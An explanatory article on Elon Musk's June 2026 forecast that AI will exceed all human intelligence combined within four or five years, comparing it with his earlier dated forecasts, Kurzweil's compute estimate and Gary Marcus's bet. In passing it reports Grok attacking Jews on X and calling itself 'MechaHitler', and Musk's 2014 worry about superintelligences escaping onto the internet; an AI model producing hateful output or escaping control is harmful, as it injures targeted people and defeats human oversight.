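# Elon Musk's June 2026 forecast that AI will exceed the sum of human intelligence in four to five years

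## What Musk posted in June 2026

On Sunday 21 June 2026 Elon Musk, who runs the rocket company SpaceX and the carmaker Tesla, posted a one-sentence forecast about artificial intelligence (AI) on the social network X: "AI probably exceeds the sum of all human intelligence in 4 or 5 years." Most forecasts about AI concern when a machine will be able to do what one person can do. Musk used the higher threshold of all people combined, and still put the probable date at 2030 or 2031.

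Musk wrote the sentence in reply to Peter Diamandis, an American entrepreneur who had posted about abundance that day. Both men use the word for a future in which machines make goods and services plentiful and cheap. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East printed both posts in *Elon Musk Predicts AI Will Eclipse Human Intelligence in 5 Years*. Diamandis wrote that abundance takes more than computing power and energy: "It's more minds." By minds he meant people who are free to invent things and solve problems. He thought population size and access to tools and resources had always limited human genius, and that moving into space would lift that limit.

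Indian outlets date Musk's reply to 22 June because of the time difference. Inshorts carried it that day as a brief of a few lines, titled *AI will probably surpass sum of human intelligence in 4-5 years*. India is nine and a half hours ahead of New York in summer, so when it was 2.30 p.m. on Sunday 21 June in New York, it was already Monday in India.

Diamandis trained as an engineer and a physician, and founded the XPRIZE Foundation, which runs public competitions with large cash prizes for new technology. In 2012 he and the journalist Steven Kotler published the book *Abundance*, so his post restated a long-held belief. He and Musk had also discussed it publicly in January 2026, when Musk went on Diamandis's podcast, *Moonshots*, and, as Fortune (2026) reported, told listeners not to worry about saving for retirement in 10 or 20 years because it wouldn't matter.

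### Musk's companies at that date

Musk had a large financial stake in AI. In 2023 he founded xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. xAI bought X in March 2025, and SpaceX bought xAI effective 2 February 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its first public sale of shares. By June, SpaceX therefore owned the rockets, the chatbot, the data centers and the social network on which Musk was posting. He was the company's chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman, and was due to hold about 82% of the votes after the sale.

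On the day of the forecast, xAI was still the usual name for what had become a division of SpaceX. Musk had written on 6 May that xAI "will be dissolved as a separate company" and become SpaceXAI, the AI products of SpaceX (China Daily, *Musk says xAI to no longer operate as separate company*, 2026). The business took its new name on 6 July (Gizmodo, 2026).

SpaceX's shares began trading on 12 June, nine days before the post. The sale raised $75 billion and made Musk the world's first trillionaire, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Shares Close 19% Higher After Historic $75 Billion IPO* (2026). Ford and Hallam (2026), in *SpaceX IPO makes Elon Musk world's first trillionaire*, described him as a trillionaire "at least on paper". Much of the investment was a bet on AI. In the first three months of 2026, SpaceX put $7.7 billion of its $10.1 billion in capital spending into its AI segment. The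 segment took in $818 million over the same period and made an operating loss of about $2.5 billion.

Musk was also chief executive of Tesla and was involved in Neuralink, which makes brain implants, and The Boring Company, which digs tunnels. Electrek (2026) highlighted SpaceX's admission in the filing that he "does not devote his full time and attention" to its businesses. Tesla is developing Optimus, a humanoid robot meant to work in places built for people. Tesla's *Q1 2026 Update* (2026) lists Optimus production lines in California and Texas as under construction, and none was working on 21 June. Tesla designed the first line to build a million robots a year. Musk expected production to start in late July or August and to be "quite slow" at first, according to UNN's *Tesla again postponed the presentation of the Optimus V3 robot* (2026).

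Electrek's reporter also accused Musk of habitually making grand announcements when he is about to raise capital. That only loosely fits this post, since SpaceX had already sold its shares and Musk named no product. But Musk still has a financial interest in the forecast, because anyone who believes that machines will soon do most of the world's thinking has a reason to pay more for SpaceX and Tesla. SpaceX had told investors in its prospectus that its technologies would help lead to "an age of abundance", and Tesla calls its mission "Amazing Abundance".

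### How the reply answers Diamandis

Diamandis argues roughly that new ideas are limited by how many people there are to think of them, and that what those people achieve is limited by the tools and resources they have. Space has room for more people and holds more resources, so he reasons that settling it raises both limits.

Musk still accepted that minds are what counts, but he changed where they come from. If AI can outthink all of humanity by 2031, the supply of minds no longer has to wait for births, schooling or settlers on Mars, and population stops being the limit. World population grows by slightly less than 1% a year, so five years of growth adds about 4% to the number of human minds. AI that exceeded the sum of human intelligence would more than double the total that people supply alone.

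MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East described Musk as contesting Diamandis's view, but one can as easily read his reply as agreement with an amendment. The amendment brings back computing power and energy, which Diamandis had played down as not enough, because machine minds run on both. SpaceX made the link explicit in its prospectus, writing that for complex reasoning compute "is directly correlated with the quality of intelligence". It therefore wants to send not only people to space, as Diamandis wanted, but also data centers on satellites, which it expects to start sending as early as 2028.

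Musk didn't address Diamandis's other limit, access to tools and resources. AI needs chips and electricity, and SpaceX itself complained that demand from data centers was outrunning supply, with American electricity generation growing by less than 3% a year between 2023 and 2025. On Musk's view, the shortage would be of power stations and chip factories instead of people. That shortage may well be easier to fix in five years, but he didn't explain why it would be.

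### Two kinds of forecast

Musk's post did not use the terms "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) or "superintelligence", which are common in debates about the future of AI. AGI means AI that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as a person, though Musk has defined it more strictly, as AI smarter than the smartest human. Superintelligence means AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. His June claim doesn't exactly match either term. A huge number of AGI systems, each no smarter than an ordinary person, might together exceed the sum of human intelligence, and a single superintelligent system might beat every living scientist at science and still get less done than eight billion people.

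Musk's June 2026 forecast gives a date when AI will exceed the intelligence of all people combined. Other forecasts give a date when AI will be smarter than any one person, and Musk has sometimes made both kinds on the same occasion. In October 2024, talking with Diamandis by video link to an investment summit in Riyadh, he guessed that AI would do anything "any human can do" within a year or two, and that it would take about three more years to do what "all humans can do combined", according to quotations published by New Atlas.

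A paraphrase can easily lose the difference between exceeding one person's intelligence and exceeding everyone's combined. Fortune (2024) reported an earlier pair of Musk's forecasts, the longer-range one being that AI would be smarter than "every human on earth" within five years. That could mean everyone combined or each person individually, and the second reading would make it another single-human forecast.

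Each forecast also has a target date, by which the event should have happened, and a horizon, the time between the day of the forecast and the target date. Someone who says "in five years" in 2024 and again in 2026 has kept the same horizon but moved the target date from 2029 to 2031.

### Reading the sentence

By writing "probably" Musk committed himself to a chance above one half and to nothing more exact. Somebody who puts the odds at 55% can use the word, and so can somebody who puts them at 95%. This matters to anyone who wants to mark the forecast later. A common scoring rule, the Brier score, takes the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't) and squares it, so that a low score is a good one:

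| Stated probability | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.2025 | 0.3025 |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 |

Being right or wrong changes a forecaster's score more when the forecast was confident. Musk gave no probability, so nobody can score his forecast. A miss wouldn't strictly refute him either, since events with a 55% chance fail to happen nearly half the time.

Four years from the post is 21 June 2030, and five years is 21 June 2031. Musk was using round numbers, so "mid-2030 to mid-2031" is about as precise as the forecast gets. It is less clear whether he meant that AI would pass the sum of human intelligence during that year or at any point before the end of it. If AI passed it in 2028, the forecast would be too cautious on the first reading but correct on the second. His wording favors the second, because he wrote that AI "exceeds" the sum in 4 or 5 years,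 and AI that passed it in 2028 would presumably still exceed it in 2031.

With *T* as the date on which AI first exceeds the sum, the weakest claim that fits his words is

P(*T* ≤ mid-2031) > ½.

A stronger and probably more natural reading is that mid-2030 to mid-2031 is Musk's median estimate, meaning he considers earlier and later dates about equally likely.

Musk's phrase "exceeds the sum" is unclear because he named no unit of intelligence and no test that would show AI had passed the total. He also didn't say whether "AI" meant one system or every system running at the time. Possible measures range from raw computing speed to useful work done, and they might not give the same date. One X user, TechySwift, immediately objected that one might as well say that all mammals together have more intelligence than all humans: "Possibly true but meaningless." The objection is that many small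 minds can add up to a large total without being able to do anything a person can't. That is a fair objection to what Musk wrote, but it would be much weaker if he meant the work AI can do.

He also gave no argument or rate of progress in the post. SpaceX had been more guarded in the prospectus it filed 18 days earlier, telling investors that progress in AI had depended partly on scaling laws, the observation that models improve with more compute, more data and greater size, and that nobody could be sure how long this would last. Companies routinely include such warnings in prospectuses, so this one is weak evidence of what Musk believes. Still, a forecast this short seems to require continued rapid improvement, through scaling or otherwise, and he didn't explain why he expected it.

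Many accounts of this exchange merge it with another from the same weekend. David Holz, the founder of the image-generation company Midjourney, suggested in a post that five million humanoid robots could build Manhattan in six months. Musk endorsed the idea, replying "Amazing abundance for all!", but the claim and its numbers are Holz's.

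## Earlier forecasts, from Kurzweil to Musk's statements of 2014 to 2023

The comparison between machines and the whole of humanity is at least two decades old. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the American inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated the computing power of one brain, multiplied it by the number of people, and worked out when falling prices would let the world buy that much compute. Musk offered no such calculation with his forecasts of 2014 to 2023, but he shares Kurzweil's belief that progress is exponential and has commented on Kurzweil's dates more than once.

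### Kurzweil's calculation

Kurzweil thought 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ calculations per second would be enough to do everything a brain does, and used the higher figure to be safe. Copying a particular person's mind would take roughly 10¹⁹, because a machine would have to imitate individual neurons. That figure assumes a hundred billion neurons with a thousand connections each, where each connection can act about 200 times a second and each action takes about a thousand calculations to imitate.

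He rounded the human population up to ten billion, so all of humanity came to

10¹⁶ × 10¹⁰ = 10²⁶ calculations per second.

On the machine side, he expected $1,000 to buy one brain's worth of compute by about 2020, and at least ten times as much by the early 2030s. He also expected the world to be spending $1 trillion a year on computing by 2030, up from $100 billion when he wrote. A trillion dollars is a billion lots of $1,000, so the machines built in a single year would supply at least

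10⁹ × 10¹⁷ = 10²⁶ calculations per second,

which is humanity's total again. The research group AI Impacts lays out these steps in AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*.

Kurzweil expected machines to match humanity's combined intelligence in the early 2030s, very close to the 2030 or 2031 of Musk's June 2026 post. People usually quote the book's later date of 2045, which is when he expected the Singularity, a change so deep that people beforehand cannot picture what follows. He thought that by the mid-2040s $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, and a year's new machines would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence. Elsewhere in the book he predicts that $1,000 of computing will overtake all human brains by 2050, so his dates are a little loose. He kept the 2045 date in his later book, *The Singularity is Nearer*.

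The method tolerates large errors in the estimate of the brain's computing power. If a brain needs 10¹⁹ calculations per second instead of 10¹⁶, humanity's total is a thousand times larger, or about ten doublings. Kurzweil thought the compute a dollar buys doubled about every year, so the date would slip by about ten years. The date is much more sensitive to the rate of growth. Going from 10¹⁷ calculations per second per $1,000 in about 2032 to 10²⁶ in 2045 takes thirty doublings in thirteen years, or one every five months. Starting from 10²⁰, the top of his range for the early 2030s, still requires a doubling every eight months. The Singularity therefore arrives in 2045 only if the doubling speeds up considerably.

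AI Impacts also noted that Kurzweil compared the machines built in one year with all the brains alive, though the group thought this made little difference if hardware lasts only a few years. It added that he didn't explain why machines with a billion times humanity's power would transform the world when machines that equaled humanity would not.

Software is a bigger problem. Kurzweil accepted that hardware was "necessary but not sufficient" for machine intelligence, and he expected scientists to learn how to write the software by reverse-engineering the brain. He expected computers to pass the Turing test by 2029, which means conversing so well that judges take them for people. AI Impacts objected that he never showed that the software would be ready in time.

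### Musk's warnings and his first dates

In two early statements about AI, both from 2014, Musk warned of its dangers but gave no date for them. On 2 August he recommended the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* on Twitter, now X, and added that AI was "Potentially more dangerous than nukes" (The New York Times, 2018). Also that year, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he suggested that AI might be humanity's "biggest existential threat" and said that with it "we are summoning the demon" (Leaf, 2017, *Elon Musk Fears A.I. He Isn’t the Only Genius to Worry*).

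He did give dates on at least seven occasions between late 2014 and the end of 2023:

| Date of forecast | Event | Horizon | Target date | Passed by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2014 | "Something seriously dangerous" | 5 years, 10 at most | November 2019, November 2024 at the latest | Yes |
| 6 June 2017 | AI better than people at every task | 13 to 23 years | 2030 to 2040 | No |
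| Late July 2020 | AI "vastly smarter than humans" | Under 5 years | Late July 2025 | Yes |
| End of May 2022 | AGI | About 7 years | 2029 | No |
| 12 July 2023 | AI smarter than any human at anything | 5 or 6 years | July 2028 to July 2029 | No |
| 14 July 2023 | AGI | About 5 to 7 years | 2028 to 2030 | No |
| 29 November 2023 | AI that matches a top novelist or makes new discoveries | Under 3 years | 29 November 2026 | Yes |

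Musk made the 2014 forecast in a comment on Edge.org, under a piece by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier. He wrote that the risk of "something seriously dangerous happening" was "in the five year timeframe. 10 years at most." He said he did not mean narrow AI, which does one kind of task. He also said that people without direct exposure to companies like DeepMind, in which he had invested, had no idea how fast the field was moving. The comment soon disappeared. He had meant it to stay private, according to SlashGear's *Elon Musk's Private Warning On AI*.

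The forecast is hard to judge, because a risk can exist without anything going wrong. On the forum thread *Musk on AGI Timeframes*, one reader suggested that mass job losses from narrow AI, or many new drugs designed with its help, would make Musk right. But Musk had ruled out narrow AI, and wrote about keeping bad "digital superintelligences" from escaping into the internet. Nothing like that had happened by November 2024, so on the natural reading he was wrong. A later commenter on the thread had already written that the prediction "was wrong, happily!"

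### The reply to the 2017 survey

Musk's 2017 forecast was more cautious, and it is the only one of the seven for which he gave something like an argument. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) had surveyed machine learning researchers on when AI would overtake people. More than 350 replied, and their combined forecast gave AI a 50% chance of outperforming humans in all tasks within 45 years. According to RealKM's review of the same title, this meant that unaided machines could do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers".

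*New Scientist* reported the result as a date of about 2060. Musk replied, "Probably closer to 2030 to 2040 imo," in a post reproduced in Teslarati's *Musk predicts AI will be better than humans at everything in 2030*. He reasoned that "2060 would be a linear extrapolation, but progress is exponential."

One can check how much acceleration this takes. Suppose the job needed 43 years of work at the pace of 2017, which is the linear path to 2060. If the pace doubles every *d* years, the work done after *t* years, measured in years at the 2017 pace, is

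(*d* / ln 2) × (2^(*t*/*d*) − 1).

For this to reach 43 by 2030, the pace has to double about every 4.4 years, while doubling every 14 years is enough to get there by 2040. Kurzweil thought the rate of progress doubled every decade, which would take about 20 years and reach 43 in 2037, well inside Musk's range. Hunter-Hart's *Elon Musk Predicts When A.I. Will Completely Surpass Humans* grouped Musk with Kurzweil at the time.

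The researchers had given their own judgments, which may already have allowed for acceleration, rather than extrapolating in a straight line to 2060. Their answers also depended heavily on the question. When Grace and colleagues asked about automating all human jobs instead of all tasks, the 50% date moved to about 120 years away. Musk was right that such figures deserved little trust, but he had no better measure of how much work remained. International Business Times' *Will Robots Take Your Job?* reported that he followed his earlier date with a post saying he hoped he was wrong.

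### "Vastly smarter than humans" by 2025

Three years later, Musk gave a much earlier date. The New York Times published an interview with him on the last weekend of July 2020, shortly after OpenAI released its language model GPT-3. He said that working with AI at Tesla had made him confident that the world was heading for AI "vastly smarter than humans", and that this was "less than five years from now". He added that this didn't mean everything would go "to hell in five years", only that things would "get unstable or weird". These quotations appear in The Irish Times' reprint, *Elon Musk*.

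Other outlets changed the claim when they repeated it. The Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk* (2020) turned "humans" into "any human", which is a stricter standard. The Independent's *Elon Musk claims AI will overtake humans 'in less than five years'* compared his date with Kurzweil's 2045 date for the Singularity, as though Musk had predicted the same event twenty years earlier. Kurzweil's 2029 date for human-level AI would have been the fairer comparison, and it was only four years later than Musk's.

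For Musk to be right, AI had to be far ahead of people across most intellectual work by late July 2025, not just in chess or written exams. "Humans" might mean ordinary people or the best experts, but "vastly" implies a wide margin in either case.

The best evidence of what Musk thought AI could do by then comes from the same month. On 10 July 2025 xAI launched Grok 4, and Musk, who had every reason to praise it, called it smarter than "almost all graduate students", according to Fortune (2025). That description still leaves some graduate students, and most of their teachers, smarter than the model. Musk also gave later dates in his subsequent forecasts. In April 2024 he expected AI "smarter than any one human" around the end of 2025, some months after the deadline in his 2020 forecast, and in January 2026 he still expected AGI later that year, as Fortune reported.

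Musk's own account of where AI stood shows that the forecast failed. Although he spoke of where the world was "headed", a time frame of under five years must refer to when it would get there. His remark about things getting weird was more accurate. In the week of the Grok 4 launch, Grok attacked Jews on X and called itself "MechaHitler".

His timing may still prove to be off by only a few years, for a milestone that the researchers in the 2017 survey expected to take decades.

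### From AGI by 2029 to the founding of xAI

At the end of May 2022, Musk told Jack Dorsey, Twitter's co-founder, that he would "be surprised if we don't have AGI" by 2029. The entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that Musk had "misled the public about how far we still have to go", and offered him a bet in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong* (2022).

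The remark looks like a retreat from the 2020 interview, since Musk now gave a later date for AGI, which is a lower bar than AI vastly smarter than humans. The two statements don't strictly conflict, because the date by which someone would be surprised not to see AGI should be later than the date he thinks most likely. Still, someone who really expected vastly superhuman AI by 2025 would hardly have needed to allow until 2029 for AGI.

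Musk announced xAI on 12 July 2023. That evening, in a live audio talk on Twitter, he told two members of Congress, Ro Khanna and Mike Gallagher, that he would be surprised not to see "digital superintelligence" in "roughly the five- or six-year timeframe". He defined it as AI "smarter than any human, at anything", according to Fox Business' *Elon Musk says ‘digital superintelligence’ could exist in 5–6 years*. This is close to what he has elsewhere called AGI, so the new name did not make the forecast much bolder. Two days later, at xAI's launch event, he said that Kurzweil's 2029 date for AGI was about right, give or take a year, according to a company summary on the forum thread *Elon Musk Announces xAI*. He also said there that nobody should call a system AGI until it has solved at least one fundamental question.

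Even while founding xAI, Musk was still mainly giving warnings about AI. NBC San Diego's *Musk Discusses His New Company XAI, ‘Superintelligence,' and China* reports that he told the two congressmen he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that this did not seem realistic. He thought a good outcome more likely than a bad one, and wanted government oversight. Salesmanship could reasonably explain his short timelines from 2023 onward, but he was already talking about five years in 2014, and before xAI he had never taken on AI as a venture of his own (Pastis, 2023). Tesla's work on AI did give him some commercial interest by 2020. People raising an alarm also have a reason to name a near date, because few people act on a distant danger.

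The last of the seven forecasts came on 29 November 2023, when the journalist Andrew Ross Sorkin interviewed Musk at the DealBook Summit, a New York Times conference. Sorkin reminded Musk that he had admitted to overstating how quickly things would happen, and asked how soon AGI would come. Musk took AGI to mean AI "smarter than the smartest human at anything", and gave the examples of writing a novel as good as J. K. Rowling's, discovering new physics or inventing new technology. He said the world was "less than three years from that point", according to the transcript published by Rev (2023).

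The deadline passed on 29 November 2026, and whether Musk was right depends on how that "or" is read. If one of the three feats is enough, he has a decent case, because AI was by then contributing to original research and invention. If AI had to beat the smartest human at anything, he was wrong again, because it still did worse than good professionals at plenty of ordinary work.

In both July and November 2023 Musk also mentioned the threshold he would use in June 2026, AI smarter than the sum of all humans. He told the congressmen this was "a higher bar", especially as people already have computers and phones to think with. If those tools count toward the human total, the bar is much harder to reach, because AI also counts toward that total whenever people use it, and only AI working on its own could exceed it. He gave no date for passing the higher bar in either talk, but in March 2024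 he wrote in reply to a clip of Kurzweil that AI would probably be smarter than all humans combined by 2029 (KTVU's *Elon Musk predicts AI will likely be smarter than 'all humans combined'*).

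## Musk's forecasts from 2024 to June 2026

From March 2024, Musk usually gave two dates, one for AI smarter than any single person and a later one for AI smarter than everybody combined. Over the next 27 months, he moved the first date from 2025 to 2026 or 2027, and the second from 2029 to 2030 or 2031.

### Four forecasts in 2024

Musk made the first pair of forecasts on 13 March 2024, according to Boys Who Cried AI, a website that lists AI predictions. He was sharing a clip from Joe Rogan's podcast in which Kurzweil said that AI would match any person by 2029, and that people now thought this conservative. Musk went further, writing that "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year" and that by 2029 it would probably be "smarter than all humans combined", as quoted in Inquirer.net's *Elon Musk: AI will be smarter than humans in 2025* (2024).

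Less than four weeks later, on 8 April, he gave an interview on X to Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund. The longest verbatim passage is in Marcus's open letter, *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*. Musk guessed that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year". Based on how fast AI hardware was growing, he also thought that the "total amount of sort of sentient compute of AI" would probably exceed all humans in five years.

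Musk gave a looser forecast elsewhere in the interview. Asked about AGI, by which he again meant AI smarter than the smartest human, he answered "probably next year, within two years", according to HeraldLIVE (2024). So his best guess was the end of 2025, and his limit was April 2026. The Irish Times (2024) reported that the forecast also depended on having enough electricity and hardware.

In his Riyadh talk that October, Musk put the two thresholds about three years apart and worked out the date aloud as "like 2029, 28, something like that", as quoted by New Atlas. His only support was a claim that AI was getting ten times better every year, and so would be 10,000 times better in four years. In remarks republished by Mind Matters, Marcus objected that Musk gave no source for the figure and ignored possible shortages of data and computing power.

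xAI was reportedly in talks at the time to raise money at a valuation of about $40 billion, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *Elon Musk says there’s a 10% to 20% chance*, pointed out. Musk had an answer ready for people who doubt his dates. He told the Riyadh audience that the press reports when he is late but not when he is early, and gave the example of Tesla's Shanghai factory, which took 11 months instead of the expected year and a half. That seems fair about factories. But he was in charge of the factory, and people had built many factories before. Nobody had ever built an AI smarter than everyone, and most of the work was going on at companies he didn't run.

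Musk made his boldest forecast in a post on X in December 2024. He wrote that AI was increasingly likely to surpass any single human by the end of 2025, and would "maybe" surpass all humans by 2027 or 2028. He put the probability that it would exceed all humans combined by 2030 at "~100%".

### 2025: the first date slips

In February 2025, Marcus wrote in Fortune that Musk's end-of-2025 date came from the scaling hypothesis, the idea that using more computing power in training is enough to produce machines that outdo people at everything. He thought much of the industry relied on the same assumption.

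By June 2025, Musk had extended his forecast to 2026. He spoke on 17 June at AI Startup School, a San Francisco event run by the start-up investor Y Combinator. Founderboat (2025) summarized his forecast as digital superintelligence "as soon as 2025 or 2026". In a Chinese transcript on Roger's Note, he was more certain, saying that if it didn't happen that year, it would definitely happen the next. The transcript is the better source because it follows the talk line by line, while a summary can easily lose that certainty. Musk had defined digital superintelligence in 2023 as AI smarter than any human at anything, so this forecast was again about AI exceeding any single human, not all humans combined.

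In September, on the *All-In* podcast, he dropped the 2025 date. He said AI might be smarter than any individual by 2026 and smarter than all of humankind by 2030, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk predicts AI could surpass human intelligence by 2030* (2025). Telecomlive's *Elon Musk predicts big on AI* gives the same two years.

### From "confident" to "probably"

Musk's interview on Diamandis's podcast *Moonshots* came out on 6 January 2026, but Diamandis and his co-host, the investor Dave Blundin, had recorded it in December 2025, according to Stellar Moments' *Elon Musk on AGI, the Singularity* (2026). The recording date explains the words "next year" in the transcript published by The Singju Post (2026), where Musk says, "I think we'll hit AGI next year in 2026." He added that he had been saying so for a while. For most of 2024 his main forecast had been 2025, although "within two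 years" also included 2026.

He also said, "I'm confident by 2030 AI will exceed the intelligence of all humans combined." Blundin called this "way pessimistic", arguing that AI that reached AGI in 2026 would then improve itself very quickly. Musk didn't defend the gap between 2026 and 2030, but agreed that progress would be fast and said that algorithms alone could get about a hundred times more intelligence out of a model of the same file size.

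*Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported the podcast forecast in January, and Fortune ran a version of the story again on 26 April. Readers in April could mistake "by 2030" for Musk's latest view, although he had already publicly given a slightly later date.

He had done so at Davos on 22 January, in conversation with Larry Fink, the head of the investment company BlackRock. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, Musk said he didn't know what would happen in ten years, but that there might be AI "smarter than any human by the end of this year", and "no later than next year". He said AI would be smarter than all of humanity collectively "probably by 2030 or 2031, call it five years from now". This was less definite than his forecast a few weeks earlier, when he had said he was "confident" and had given the year as 2030.

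In February he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, that he would be surprised if "digital human emulation" were not solved by the end of 2026. He meant AI able to do anything a person with a computer can do. This target is narrower than AI smarter than any human, but it is easier to test, because an employer could give the AI a desk job and check whether it does the work.

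At Diamandis's Abundance Summit, which Blockchain News (2026) dates to 12 March, Musk said that AI was building its own successors "to a large degree" but still needed people, and that the process might be fully automatic by the end of 2026 and "not later than next year". Asked whether a hard takeoff would follow, meaning a sudden runaway improvement in AI, he answered, "We're in the hard takeoff. Right now." These quotations come from TeamDay's summary of the talk. In a conversation with Diamandis reported by 24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon Musk Says AI Will Exceed Human Intelligence* (2026), Musk said that AI using a million times as much electricity as all of civilization would still take only about a millionth of the sun's energy. This comparison describes how far AI could eventually go but doesn't indicate when.

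| Date and occasion | Single-human target | All-humans target | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 March 2024, X | 2025 | 2029 | "Probably" for both |
| 8 April 2024, Tangen interview | End of 2025, April 2026 at the latest | April 2029 | "My guess" and "probably" |
| October 2024, Riyadh | October 2025 to October 2026 | 2028 or 2029 | "Possibly" for one human, "probably" for the three years after |
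| December 2024, X | End of 2025 | 2027 or 2028, 2030 at the latest | "Maybe" for 2027 or 2028, "~100%" for 2030 |
| 17 June 2025, AI Startup School | 2025 or 2026 | None quoted | Certain of 2026 at the latest |
| September 2025, *All-In* | 2026 | 2030 | "Could", in news reports |
| December 2025, *Moonshots* (published January 2026) | 2026 | 2030 | "I think" for one human, "confident" for all |
| 22 January 2026, Davos | End of 2026, 2027 at the latest | 2030 or 2031 | "Might" for 2026, "probably" for all humans |
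| February 2026, Patel interview | End of 2026, for computer work only | None quoted | Would "be surprised" otherwise |
| 12 March 2026, Abundance Summit | None quoted | None quoted | "Not later than next year" for AI that improves itself unaided |
| 21 June 2026, X | None | Mid-2030 to mid-2031 | "Probably" |

### How far the all-humans date moved

The posts of March 2024 and June 2026 are 2.27 years apart. "By 2029" could mean the start of that year or the end of it, so mid-2029 is a reasonable middle. The middle of "4 or 5 years" from June 2026 is the end of 2030. On those figures the target date moved by a year and a half, and

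slippage = 1.5 ÷ 2.27 ≈ 0.66,

which is about eight months for every year that went by. Somebody who kept to his original date would have a slippage of 0, and somebody for whom the event is always five years off would have a slippage of 1. Musk is somewhere in between, and closer to the second.

The slippage depends a lot on how one reads his round numbers. If he meant the end of 2029 in the first post and mid-2030 in the second, it is only 0.2. If he meant the start of 2029 and mid-2031, it is 1.1, which means the predicted date moved back faster than time passed. The Tangen interview is perhaps a cleaner comparison, since there too he counted in years from the day he spoke. He said five years in April 2024 and "4 or 5" in June 2026, so the later end of his forecast moved back one year for each year that passed, and the earlier end about half a year.

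If Musk kept revising his forecast at the middle rate, his horizon would shrink by only about a third of a year each year. It was 4.5 years in June 2026, so it would reach zero in about 13 years, around 2039. This date deserves little weight because it comes from extending a line through two points and is based on how Musk revises his forecasts, not on AI's progress.

Musk's date for AI exceeding all humans combined didn't move steadily either. It came closer during 2024, reaching "maybe" 2027 or 2028 that December, but had moved out to 2030 by September 2025. His date for AI exceeding any single human slipped at a similar rate, from the end of 2025 in the Tangen interview to the end of 2026 at Davos, a delay of one year over 1.8 years.

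Throughout, the gap between the two dates stayed at roughly three to five years. In Riyadh Musk openly got the second date by adding three years to the first, and he may have been doing something similar ever since. If so, each delay to the first date pushes back the second. Blundin's objection applies here, because three or four more years is a long time to wait if AI can build its own successors from 2027. Electricity might explain the wait, though Musk didn't make that connection himself. He told Fink that power was the limiting factor in deploying AI, and power stations take years to build however capable the software is.

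### Near-certainty in 2024, "probably" in 2026

In December 2024 Musk was almost certain that AI would exceed all humans combined by 2030. Eighteen months later he thought it would "probably" do so by a date that was, if anything, later. People who are 99% sure of something don't usually say "probably", although the two statements are compatible. If mid-2030 to mid-2031 was his median estimate, he now gave about even odds to something he had recently treated as almost certain.

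Such a large change should be rare. Suppose "~100%" meant 99%, which leaves a 1% doubt. If a forecaster's probabilities are sound, his future doubt must average out to his current doubt. A 1% doubt can therefore grow to 40% in at most one case in forty, because more cases would push the average above 1%. So either Musk had seen some very bad news for AI by June 2026, or 99% was too high to begin with. AI kept improving quickly over those months, which suggests the second explanation.

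Musk may also not have changed his mind much and may just like the word "probably", which he used in March and April 2024 and again at Davos. On that view, the December 2024 post was a more enthusiastic exception among looser guesses. It is the only all-humans forecast in the table with a numerical probability, so it is the only one anyone can score. At 99%, the Brier score would be 0.0001 if he is right and 0.98, nearly the worst possible, if he is wrong.

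### Whether the June post narrowed the window

Musk's June forecast of "4 or 5 years" is essentially a repeat of his Davos forecast of "five years from now". Five years from the Davos talk is 22 January 2031, and the middle of the June range is about 21 December 2030, a month earlier. The June horizon is about six months shorter mainly because five months had passed between the two statements.

Taken literally, the window narrowed from two calendar years ("2030 or 2031") to one (mid-2030 to mid-2031) because the later forecast counts whole years from a day in June. Musk probably did not mean to rule out February 2030 or October 2031. The June forecast was later and less confident than the one in the *Moonshots* interview.

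The Davos comparison is to his credit in one respect. Between January and June 2026 his all-humans date did not slip at all.

### The forecast for the end of 2025

By the end of 2025, the best models were better than nearly everyone at some hard intellectual tasks. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score, although a few of the teenage contestants solved all six. Models did far worse at ordinary paid work. In October 2025, the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI published the Remote Labor Index, a test of AI agents on 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The best agent completed 2.5% of them to a standard a client would accept.

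Musk's own remarks in the *Moonshots* interview, recorded in the month of his deadline, are even stronger evidence that AI was not yet smarter than any human. He predicted AGI for the following year. "AI can't do rocket engineering yet," he said, though he thought it probably would be able to in 2026. When Blundin mentioned that he had recently tried to design a circuit with AI and that it was "not happening yet", Musk answered, "Very soon, though." He thought AI could already do half or more of the jobs that don't involve handling physical things, but even if he was right, up to half of those jobs were still beyond it.

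The forecast therefore failed. Musk's condition about power and hardware doesn't change this, because by his own account electricity had not yet run short. He told Fink in January 2026 that chip production would outrun the electricity supply "very soon, maybe even later this year".

Musk told Tangen that he meant smarter than the smartest human, and told the Riyadh audience that he meant able to do anything any human can do. A model that can't design a rocket meets neither definition. His forecast would look more accurate if "smarter than any one human" referred to range, since by 2025 no living person could match a good model's range across law, medicine, programming and dozens of languages.

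### Marcus's bet

The day after the Tangen interview, Marcus offered Musk a $1 million bet that AI smarter than the smartest individual humans would not exist by the end of 2025. The investor Damion Hankejh quickly raised the offer to $10 million. Musk didn't reply to Marcus, and Musk's staff didn't reply when The Wall Street Journal asked about the bet. On a prediction market set up by one of Marcus's readers, 93% thought Musk would not take it.

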